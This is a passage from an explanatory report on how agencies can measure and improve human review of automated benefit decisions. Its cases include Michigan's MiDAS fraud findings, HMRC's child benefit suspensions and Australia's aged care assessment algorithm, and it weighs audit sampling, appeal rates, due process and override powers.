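| Share of confirmed stops that are wrong | 5.8% | 1.0% |

The two agencies have the same override rate, although the first wrongly stops benefits for more than five times as many people. Checking whether the overrides were justified would not reveal this, since the first agency does slightly better on that measure. The difference shows up only in the cases that officials confirmed. In a random sample of 300 confirmed stops, an auditor with the payslips would expect to find about 18 wrong ones at the first agency and three at the second.

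Asking organisations how much they check has the same weakness, because both housing agencies could truthfully report that they check everything. Among British organisations that use AI, 84% report checking its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026).

### Measuring the catch rate

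The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant cases with known errors, as the Dutch regulator suggests. The agency could add 50 to the month's 10,000 proposals, count how many the officials reject, and remove them all before any letter goes out. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would reject about 15, and reviewers who catch 70% would reject about 35. Chance would usually move either count by no more than six or seven, so 50 cases are enough to distinguish the two rates but too few to rank individual officials, who would see about a dozen each in a team of four.

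Planted cases work best when they resemble real errors. The agency can copy the files of people who won their appeals, including Reid's, and change the names. It can also ask outsiders, such as advisers at tenants' organisations, for cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that people consulted on an automated system could supply scenarios to test its limits. Officials should know that the agency plants cases, but not which ones.

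In a blind second review, another official decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the program's result or the first official's answer. Unlike a test with planted errors, this can find errors that nobody anticipated. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 proposals, and the second official, who has the payslips, finds 56 wrong. The first official had rejected 17 of these 56, which suggests a catch rate of about 30%. The first official rejected 24 wrong proposals in total. If those are about 30% of all the errors, the sample contains about 79 errors.

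The estimate assumes that the two officials miss errors independently. If neither can see that a payment was for earlier weeks, both will miss every case like Reid's, and the estimate will overstate the first official's catch rate. Blind review also takes a lot of staff time. At 20 minutes a case, 1,000 cases take 333 hours, more than a month's work for two people. Most agencies would use a smaller sample and accept a less precise estimate.

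Neither test covers tenants whose benefit the program leaves unchanged. Some of them earn more than the limit, which the program may miss because their employer reports late, and they may later face a large debt. The agency therefore needs to audit a random sample of the unchanged cases. If 1% of these cases were wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing no errors, so finding none rules out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

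The method has limits that an agency could easily overlook when it reports the result:

- If the agency pays 200,000 tenants, a rate just under 1% still means almost 2,000 wrong cases.
- If the auditor finds one error, 300 cases are no longer enough. The agency would need about 475 with no more than one error.
- If the auditors themselves catch only 70% of errors, they need about 430 clean cases.
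- If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will come back clean only 22% of the time, so a fairly good system will usually fail this test.

The sample also has to be random. For the yearly audit of English councils' housing benefit, DWP's *HBAP Module 6 approach and testing strategy* specifies an initial sample with an "equitable spread" that includes higher-risk cases and relevant ones from earlier years. That is a sensible way to look for errors, but finding none in 300 cases chosen this way would not support the 1% calculation.

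### Recording what reviewers do

Logs that record reasons show why officials disagree with the program. Suppose 150 of the 240 correct overrides at the first agency are logged with the reason "pay belongs to earlier weeks". The agency then knows that it has to change how the program divides pay among weeks. If the log recorded only "rejected", the agency could not tell from it that those 150 overrides had the same cause.

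Confirmations need a log too, because they contain the errors that reviewers missed. The system could automatically record whether the official opened the payroll record and how long the case was on screen. The Ombudsman's guide adds the legal authority of whoever acted at each stage and every change to the system or the legislation behind it, which agencies may forget to record. If the agency changed the division in June, an auditor needs to know which version produced Reid's $910 in March.

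DWP requires councils to log a good deal about each housing benefit review, including:

- the dates when the review began and ended
- the weekly benefit before and after
- how the council found the change, and when it took effect
- the amount of any underpayment or overpayment, and the cause of an overpayment.

Such records are enough to calculate how many days a review took and how often reviews changed the award, but they do not show how many minutes an official spent or what the official read. The outcome codes also omit some detail when a review finds several past errors. DWP's 2021 guidance, *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, says that if the current payment is unchanged, the council should normally set these errors against each other and record the net result. A council that finds it underpaid a tenant £200 in one year and overpaid £300 in another would record an overpayment.

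The guidance also describes a performance measure that can reward the wrong result. DWP scores each council by dividing the reductions in benefit it achieved by the reductions a model predicted. If the model predicts £100,000 and the council cuts £90,000, it scores 0.9. Increases do not count. DWP says it leaves them out because unreported changes that reduce benefit are far greater, in number and value, than those that increase it, and because including both would complicate the measure. That is fair if the aim is to find overpayments, but wrongly stopping Reid's benefit would also raise the agency's score, while preventing the mistake would not.

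Ending a claim because the claimant did not answer can also count as a successful review, and the council records it as a decrease. Some of these claimants will no longer have been entitled, but others may have been in hospital or not understood the form.

HMRC had a similar gap in its child benefit figures. During the pilot it tracked the number of matches, the number of suspected frauds, the losses it prevented and the share of cases confirmed as fraudulent. After the expansion went wrong, it could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore payments to eligible people. The auditor recommended that HMRC monitor claimants' experience alongside compliance.

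The date of measurement also matters. In November and December 2025, HMRC had found only 8% of its closed cases ineligible. For the same group of enquiries, the figure was 41% in February and 39% in July. HMRC had cleared many obviously eligible people first, and the later cases probably include people who never replied, because its process ends payments to those who do not respond. Marks reports an encouraging result for the restarted scheme: almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100 enquiries by then, so that share may change a good deal.

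An overall rate can also hide a group for whom the program hardly works. HMRC sent enquiries to 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. Some had flown out but come home through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border, so the airline data did not record their return. Breaking down the results by place after the first few hundred cases would probably have revealed the problem.

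### Deciding which cases get a reviewer

Few agencies can give every case 20 minutes, so they have to choose how to divide their review time. The table assumes that the housing agency's program makes 800 wrong proposals a month, that officials who spend 20 minutes on each case catch 70% of the errors, and that the riskiest fifth of the proposals contains 60% of the errors.

| What officials review | Staff | Wrong stops caught | Errors missed |
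|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposed stop | 24 | 560 | Tenants whom the program wrongly keeps paying |
| The riskiest fifth | 5 | 336 | The same, plus every error with a low risk score |
| A random 5% | 1 | 28 | Nearly all individual errors, though the agency learns how common they are |
| All adverse cases from scratch; the program may only continue benefits | 48, at 40 minutes each | Depends on how often officials err on their own | Tenants whom the program wrongly keeps paying |

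**Reviewing every adverse decision** suits an agency mainly worried about people like Reid. Britain has come close to it for earnings data. DWP's *Verify Earnings and Pensions Alerts service* (2018) describes a system that notifies councils of changes in housing benefit claimants' income as they happen, much as the payroll record reached Reid's agency. In 2023–24, councils could share up to £9.7 million for this work if they processed every task and accurately recorded the outcome, according to DWP's *Funding for the Verify Earnings and Pension service* (2023). Those conditions measure whether councils finish the work, so a council could meet them with three-minute reviews.

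Reviewing by risk makes better use of a small team. Five officials who spend 20 minutes on each of the riskiest cases catch 336 errors, while four who skim everything catch 240. But no one looks at the other 8,000 stops, 320 of which are wrong, and under British law all 8,000 would be solely automated decisions. Reid's case would probably be among them, because she has had the same job and pay for a long time and a score based on past errors would likely rate her as low-risk.

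Risk scores can also send officials to the wrong cases. DWP's early model gave high scores to people in supported accommodation, whose claims were two to three times as likely to end as other claims. The model did not account for whether the council had just reviewed a claim, so DWP let councils decide whether to review these cases again. In 2020 it had asked councils to concentrate on the 400,000 highest-scoring claims nationally. For 2026–27 it is paying them to review all standard claims by people of pension age, apart from one small category, and they do not have to follow the order of the scores.

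**Sampling** corrects very few cases, but it takes little staff time and gives the agency an unbiased estimate of its error rate. It works best alongside one of the other methods. An agency that reviews by risk should also send a few randomly chosen low-scoring cases to officials, because otherwise it will never find the errors the score misses.

If an agency automates only favourable results, officials have no proposal to agree with, which removes one cause of automation bias. The program's errors are then wrong decisions to keep paying a tenant, who seldom complains. The public bears the cost at first, but the tenant may bear it later if the agency demands the money back.

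Fixing the program may help more than any of these. Suppose 500 of the 800 wrong proposals involve back pay, and the agency changes the program to ask tenants about any sudden jump in pay before it proposes a stop. That leaves 300 wrong proposals. Four officials who catch 30% of them would let 210 wrong stops through, fewer than the 240 that 24 officials let through with the old program.

The agency would still need officials who can decide a case without the program. The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to plan for a system that fails or that nobody can update in time after the law changes, and to make sure a trained officer can then make the decision by hand and explain it to the applicant. If the housing agency keeps only four reviewers and they have only ever pressed "confirm", nobody there will be able to do this.

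## Review after the decision has taken effect

If the housing agency's four reviewers left and nobody replaced them, all 800 wrong proposals a month to stop payments would take effect. A manager might still defend the arrangement because the privacy policy discloses the program, every letter explains how to appeal, and people who wrongly lose money have a strong reason to complain. The manager might add that officials could spend their time on disputed cases instead of reading thousands of correct proposals, and that appellants bring their payslips, which the reviewers never had.

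Whether this works depends on how many people appeal. Suppose 10% of the 800 do, and 70% of those win. The agency corrects 56 decisions, and the other 744 cost those tenants a total of $156,240 a week. Fairer hearings would help little, because the agency would correct only 80 decisions even if every appeal succeeded. If 30% appealed, it would correct 168 at the same 70% success rate.

A minister could not tell from the agency's own statistics that 8% of its decisions were wrong. Suppose 2% of the 9,200 people whose benefits were correctly stopped also appeal, and all of them lose. The agency then receives 264 appeals and loses 21% of them. It can also report that it reversed only 0.56% of its 10,000 decisions.

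### Seven steps to a refund

An appeal starts only if the affected person asks for it, and the same is true of human intervention under British law. The table uses invented numbers to trace the 800 tenants through each step, and shows how Reid could have failed at any of them.

| Step | What could have stopped Reid | Tenants left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | The letter goes to an old address | 700 |
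| Understand the reason | The letter says only that her income is above the limit | 300 |
| Find the route in time | The help line is busy, and 28 days pass | 200 |
| Gather proof and appeal | Her employer takes five weeks to say which weeks the back pay covers | 80 |
| Wait | She moves somewhere cheaper and drops the appeal | 72 |
| Win | The second official sees the same payroll total as the first | 56 |
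| Be repaid | She gets $2,310, but nothing for late fees on her rent | 56 |

Disclosure helps most with the second step, understanding the reason. If one more sentence in the letter let 600 people understand it instead of 300, and people then dropped out at the same rates, 160 would appeal and 112 would win. That is a large gain for one sentence, but 688 wrong decisions would still stand.

Some people have sensible reasons to give up on an appeal. A tenant who is about to move in with a partner, for example, may have only $840 to gain. Others give up because they are ill, read English poorly or work two jobs, and these people may need the money most.

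### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency relied on much the same arrangement between October 2013 and August 2015. Its program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared claimants' records with information from employers and other agencies, and decided by itself whether a discrepancy was fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court, describes the system as the people who sued said it worked, because the court had to accept their account at that stage of the case.

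The program sometimes averaged earnings as Robodebt did, though over three months instead of a year, and flagged people who had truthfully reported no income for some of those weeks.

The program then sent a questionnaire that did not explain what the agency suspected, and allowed ten days for a reply. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why the person had felt entitled to benefits. The first answer listed was "I needed the money". Certain answers led to a fraud finding, as did failing to reply.

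Many people did not respond because they never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old and put the questionnaires in online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened. Claimants had 30 days to appeal the finding, but according to the complaint, most learned of it too late. The state's auditor found that the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

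The penalty was four times the benefits received, on top of repayment, so a person who received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, learned of a 2014 finding in December 2015, when the agency refused a new claim. She later lost her home for not paying rent, according to the Sixth Circuit. The agency took more than $14,000 from the wages of Jason Doss, a Ford worker, and said Doss still owed nearly $70,000, according to Bridge Michigan.

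After switching off automatic fraud findings, the agency re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Staff had played some part in a further 28,000 cases, but the agency still reversed about 44% of those it had re-examined by May 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference between these rates does not measure the effect of staff involvement.

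By that August, the agency had re-examined more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Some of these people may still have owed money for an ordinary overpayment, since an honest mistake is not fraud. But better hearings could not have helped any of them, because none had asked for a hearing.

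### What the courts did about it

On paper, a claimant in Michigan could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. These stages later helped two of the agency's supervisors defend themselves.

One federal case ended in early 2017 with a settlement that made binding the practices the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had adopted after it stopped automatic findings, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

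In the Cahoo case, people sought damages from individual officials and contractors. Qualified immunity protects American officials from having to pay damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim go ahead, reasoning that the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was long established and that using a computer did not change that right.

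According to the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. The agency's director replied that staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. The trial judge considered the questionnaires inadequate because they did not specify the alleged wrongdoing, and denied immunity to the director and one other supervisor.

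In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit reversed the lower court's ruling. Only four claimants remained because the trial judge had declined to let the case proceed as a class action. None had lost a current payment. Each had received a fraud finding about benefits already paid, with 30 days to protest, and the state took money only months or years later. The majority held that no earlier case made this process clearly unlawful, and did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

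State courts gave claimants a better result. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights, with two exceptions. In January 2024, nearly nine years into the case, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

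The agency's own re-examination reached many more people than the lawsuits did, and sooner. Without it, the state could have cited five stages of appeal and tens of thousands of unchallenged findings.

### Child benefit in Britain

HMRC's travel-data checks put a similar burden on parents, though HMRC restored most of the wrongly stopped payments within months. Marks reported that about 14,400 of the 23,794 child benefit claims HMRC suspended proved eligible. HMRC told the National Audit Office that this was not automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend.

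HMRC suspended payments first both to save money and to make parents do the checking. An internal document described the expected effect as "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The document's forecast was that about 64% of the cases would be ineligible, but the actual figure was 39%.

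HMRC's equality assessment had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible parents. Those who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with 73 questions about themselves and their partners. They had a month to reply, and HMRC ended payments to those who did not. A family with two children now receives £44.95 a week in child benefit, so after eight weeks without payments it has £359.60 less for food and bills.

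Calls from parents rose in October, and HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It ran a simplified payroll check on the cases already open and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. These parents, more than a fifth of those suspended, had not needed to prove anything because HMRC already held records of their jobs. The check was looser than the one in the pilot, so it may have cleared a few people who had left the UK. HMRC also let parents confirm their eligibility by phone and gave them four more weeks to reply. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the enquiries into parents it found eligible.

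Few parents challenged a final decision. By April 2026 HMRC had reopened 507 of roughly 9,500 findings of ineligibility, about 5%, because the parent asked for a reconsideration. The number of ineligible parents fell by about 300 between March and July, which suggests that many of those who asked succeeded. The 5% is weak evidence of how many errors remain, since many of the parents who did not ask really had moved abroad.

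HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. It paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, about one in 280 of the parents it found eligible. HMRC pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. That could mean that most parents suffered little, or that they did not want to fill in more forms after the first round. HMRC did not collect the information needed to tell which explanation was right.

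Under the restarted scheme, a parent who does not answer within the first month loses the payments but has another month to send evidence before HMRC makes a final decision. HMRC now asks for two kinds of proof of residence instead of four and lets parents upload them. It no longer opens enquiries into parents from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, or into claims for children born after the absence. It has also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, which make it less likely to pick out people who flew out and came back by sea or rail.

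### What American due process requires

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property "without due process of law". American courts treat a benefit as property if the law entitles the person to it. The guarantee applies whatever technology the agency uses, so it covers the fixed-rule programs that the White House memo on AI leaves out.

In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), New York City welfare recipients objected that the city stopped their payments first and offered a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a poor person whose aid stops by mistake loses "the very means by which to live while he waits". Recipients were entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence in person and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker.

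Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three factors, which courts still use:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much an added safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

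Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and the decision rested mainly on medical reports, which a hearing was less likely to improve. The agency had also told George Eldridge its tentative conclusion and let him respond in writing before it stopped his benefits. The Court considered reversal rates, which were 58.6% among reconsidered decisions that people appealed and 3.3% overall, but thought that such figures rarely settle whether a process is fair. Like the housing agency's 21% and 0.56%, these rates leave out errors that nobody challenged.

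If Reid's agency were American, her interest would be strong. The benefit is $210 of the $730 she has to live on each week, and she receives it because her income is low. That puts her closer to the welfare recipients than to Eldridge, although she still has her wages.

The risk of error also counts in her favour. The program is wrong in 8% of its proposals, and a payslip would expose many of those errors. She may not need an oral hearing to correct them. A letter that showed the $3,640, the division by four and the $910, and gave her two weeks to reply, would probably be enough. An agency that had never measured its error rate would have trouble arguing about the risk of error.

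The government has a real financial interest in stopping benefits promptly. If the agency waited two weeks before every stop, it would pay about $3.9 million a month to people who no longer qualify, and might recover only part of it. It could instead wait only where reported pay had jumped. Suppose this covered 1,500 proposals a month, of which 500 were back-pay errors. Waiting would then cost $420,000 in payments to the other 1,000 people. If 300 of those 500 tenants replied in time, they would avoid losing a total of $693,000, assuming each would otherwise have waited as long as Reid did. On these figures, a court would probably require notice and a chance to respond before the benefit stops, and one that followed Goldberg closely would also require a hearing.

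Due process can also apply to the formula itself. In K.W. v. Armstrong, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after it cut many of their care budgets, which it calculated with a statistical formula. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The formula's developers had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and gaps, and built it from the rest. The state had offered appeals throughout, but in 2016 a federal judge still ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily.

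### When the reviewer can only run the program again

Even a tenant who completes every step needs a reviewer who can change the result. The Guardian reported in December 2025 on plans for Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme under which a computer program would turn a standardised assessment into a funding plan that staff could not amend. The Administrative Review Tribunal can now decide such cases afresh, but under the plans it would only be able to send the person back for another assessment. The final design may differ, because the law governing the scheme was still changing in 2026, when Parliament received the bill on "evaluative determinations".

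A new assessment helps if the first assessor made a mistake, such as recording that someone can walk unaided when they cannot, but it does not help a person whose need the program does not measure. Suppose a participant has seizures at night and needs a carer who stays awake, but the assessment only asks how many hours of help the person needs during the day. A second assessor would ask the same questions, get the same answers and produce the same budget. The tribunal could accept all of the participant's evidence and still have no way to pay for the carer.

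Reid's case has the same problem. If the second official could only rerun the housing program on the payroll record, it would divide $3,640 by four again. The remedy she needs depends on the kind of error:

| What went wrong | Running the program again | Reviewer who can set the result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typed $920 instead of $290 | Corrects it, once someone fixes the entry | Corrects it |
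| Back pay counted in the wrong weeks | Repeats the error | Corrects it for this tenant |
| The program has no field for a relevant fact | Repeats the error | Corrects it for this person |
| The statute's limit is harsh but correctly applied | Same result | Same result, unless the statute allows exceptions |

The last row addresses the common objection that letting reviewers depart from the program would undermine consistency and the budget. A reviewer who departs from the software is still bound by the statute. An official who found that Reid earned $640 a week would be applying the $700 limit correctly for the first time. The objection is stronger for disability support, where the law asks for a judgement about need and two reviewers may reasonably differ by thousands of dollars. An agency can limit these differences with guidance and published decisions, without removing the reviewer's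 power to say that a budget is too low.

### Correcting everyone affected

Correcting one decision does not remove the cause of the error. Terry Carney, whose assessment of the reforms after Robodebt is discussed above, was also a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. In 2017 Carney ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against the ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Individual recipients won their cases, but Centrelink kept using averages for other recipients until November 2019.

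The law could instead let an appeal body order a search for similar cases, or require the agency to search whenever successful appeals share a cause. Suppose the housing agency must search after three such appeals. Of the 500 tenants whose claims are wrongly stopped each month because of back pay, 35 would win on appeal at the invented rates, so the third success would come quickly. Officials would then reopen every stopped claim with a sudden jump in pay. Reviewing 1,500 claims at 20 minutes each would take 500 hours and cost $25,000. If officials caught 70% of the 465 errors that appeals had missed, they would correct about 325 more decisions for roughly $77 each.

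Governments have reasons to resist letting a tribunal order an agency to search for similar cases. A judge who has seen only one tenant's file may misjudge how many others resemble it, and could commit the agency to months of work. It would be safer for the tribunal to order the search but let the agency design it and report how many cases it reopened and what it found. The agency would need to have kept the payroll records and the version of the code it used, or it could not tell whom to look for.

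## When disclosed systems lose public and political support

An agency that reopens every similar case can show that it corrects its errors, but it may still have to persuade parliament and the public that its system is fair. Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tried and failed to do this for most of 2026 with the Integrated Assessment Tool, which classifies older people for funded care at home. The department had never hidden the tool and had publicly described the trials and consultations behind it. An assessor fills in the answers after talking to the older person.

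### How the tool sets a budget

Assessors from organisations under contract to the department interview the applicant and record their physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The questions come from 11 existing assessment instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. One algorithm uses the answers to assign the applicant one of eight funding levels, from $10,731 to $78,106 a year. A second sets a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits for the money. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it is closer to Reid's fixed-rule program than to a statistical model.

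The assessor still helps prepare the support plan and can approve some services within the limits of the result, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. But neither the assessor nor the delegate, the official who formally approves the care, can replace the funding level or the priority, even if both think either one is clinically wrong.

Suppose an 83-year-old man with Parkinson's disease showers safely in the morning but often falls in the evening, when his medication has worn off. If the form has one box for showering and the assessor ticks "independent", nobody can take the evenings into account later. If that puts him one level too low, he loses between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, depending on the level.

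An assessor who cannot change the result can still change the answers entered on the form. The assessor in this case could tick "needs help", which is true for part of the day, and see whether the level rises. This would be an unlogged override, so the department would not learn that its form handles Parkinson's badly. Applicants' results would also depend on how far their assessor was willing to stretch an answer.

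### The case for removing the override

Until November 2025, assessors could overrule the tool. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove this power, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. On 14 October 2025, 18 days before the change took effect, officials were still circulating "dot points on override" marked as highly important, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

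The department's main defence is that aged care money is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently. This is a serious argument, because if one of two neighbours with the same needs gets a more generous assessor, the extra money is not available to somebody still in the queue. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

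HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, also said in a radio interview on 24 March that the wait for an assessment had fallen from up to ten months to consistently under one month. Rae argued that $4 billion left unspent after past over-allocations could now go to people who needed it.

Ten months was the worst case under the old arrangements. The audit office puts the average wait in October 2025 at 53.5 days, excluding hospital assessments, so the typical improvement was much smaller than Rae's comparison suggests. A quick assessment can also be wrong. The unspent money is better evidence for Rae's side, because it suggests assessors used to approve more than some people needed. But people may leave money unspent because they cannot find a carer.

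Whether care is scarce is disputed. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP for the minor party Centre Alliance, told parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited industry figures suggesting that providers could have served 30,000 more people. Rae blamed the underspend on providers' limited capacity. If Rae is right, carers' hours are scarce and have to be rationed even when there is enough money.

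### What the department had tested

The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023. It also said that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

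A second gap is that a trial of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and whether two assessors record the same answers, but not whether those answers lead to the right amount of money. According to Aged Care Guide, officials told a Senate hearing that the department had never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. Aged Care Guide also reports that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

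According to the article in Hindustan Times, the best way to build a tool for estimating care needs is to assess many people, see what care they need, and then check whether the services they received gave them good results. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from the answers how much support a person would need. Experts can disagree about this, and each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate.

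If each of the 11 instruments were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of applicants. The 57% is not an estimate of the tool's accuracy, because many of those errors would be too small to move an applicant to another level. Nobody outside the department can tell which errors would change an applicant's level without running the algorithm.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. An instrument that prompts a clinician to ask about falls and memory can be useful even if its score is rough, because the clinician can discount the score, but the score has to be much more accurate if nobody can discount it.

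### From complaints to an investigation

On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She was referring to Robodebt, and Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison. On 20 February, crossbench MPs wrote to Rae that many of their constituents were having trouble with the new system (*Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, 2026). In an open letter, 21 federal politicians called for the return of human oversight.

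By April, roughly 1% of the people assessed since November had requested a review (about 800 requests), assuming assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people dispute such decisions, reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy over three months.

Aged Care Guide accounts for the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
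| Reviewers upheld the decision | 92 |
| Reviewers varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| The applicant withdrew | 215 |
| The applicant had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they considered. This percentage doesn't estimate the tool's general error rate, because people with an obvious mistake in their file are more likely to ask for a review. The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some people may have got a new assessment instead, and others may have given up, moved into a nursing home or died.

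The Ombudsman began investigating in April. Critics objected that the office would examine complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The federal commissioners for human rights and age discrimination welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed several features of the programme that might be undermining its aim of helping people stay at home, including flaws in the tool, long waits, rising prices and the fees that older people pay.

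At the Senate's April hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not overrule the algorithm and it did not use their written observations. Assessors still supply the algorithm's data, which matters because wrong answers will produce a wrong result. But although they are the skilled people in the room, they cannot check that result.

### What the Ombudsman found

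On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, welcomed this but considered it unclear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a person's result. Reproducing a result is a good test of disclosure for a rules-based program. An expert who has the rules and the man's answers should be able to work out his level, then change the answer about showering and see whether the level changes.

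Anderson's 104-page report followed on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had complied with neither of the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department's statements about past trials and consultations also gave the impression that these concerned the current model.

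Some findings concern the assessors. The department had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts, had not verified that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, and had made poor use of complaints to detect faults. These failures would matter even if the algorithm were perfect, because its calculations depend on what the assessors enter. They also complicate the case for letting assessors override it, because an unqualified assessor might do so badly.

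Anderson wrote that the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. Anderson concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. This conclusion is awkward for the department, whose main argument for the tool was consistency.

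The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so the critics in April had been partly right. One complaint in the report came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. Her case shows how a disputed priority can affect a person, but not whether the algorithm ranked her wrongly relative to others in the queue.

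Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. That is a small number compared with 200,000 assessments a year, but providers see only some cases, and nobody was looking for errors systematically. Providers also earn more when their clients get larger budgets, so their examples need independent checking.

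Anderson could reach a firm conclusion without an error rate because the office was asking whether the department had acted reasonably. The department had made decisions about people's care that nobody could correct at the time, could not show that it had tested the current version of the tool, and had not explained the results. This conduct would be unreasonable even if the tool later proved accurate.

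### Who would be able to change a result

One of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department merely "noted" this recommendation and pointed to an escalation process for complex cases.

That process began as a political concession. In June the opposition's Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override, as described in HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it although Labor opposed it. Rae then promised that the government would create its own mechanism, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The government announced the new review route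 on 16 October, ten days before Anderson's report, and expects it to open in January 2027.

In late November the Senate committee examining the programme issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians intervene at the point of assessment.

| Proposal | Who changes the result | When | In which cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's review route | The department, after an assessor refers the case | After the algorithm has produced its result | Exceptional circumstances |
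| Ombudsman's recommendation | The delegate | When making the decision | Clinically inappropriate, or against the person's best interests |
| Senate's bill | A qualified assessor | During the assessment process | The tool has understated the person's needs or priority |
| Senate committee | A clinician | At the assessment | For the law to define |

The man with Parkinson's would probably succeed under the last three, but under the government's route he would have to be exceptional, and Parkinson's is common. If a form regularly fails people with a common disease, the word "exceptional" excludes the cases that most need correcting. Anderson also doubted that the route would be enough.

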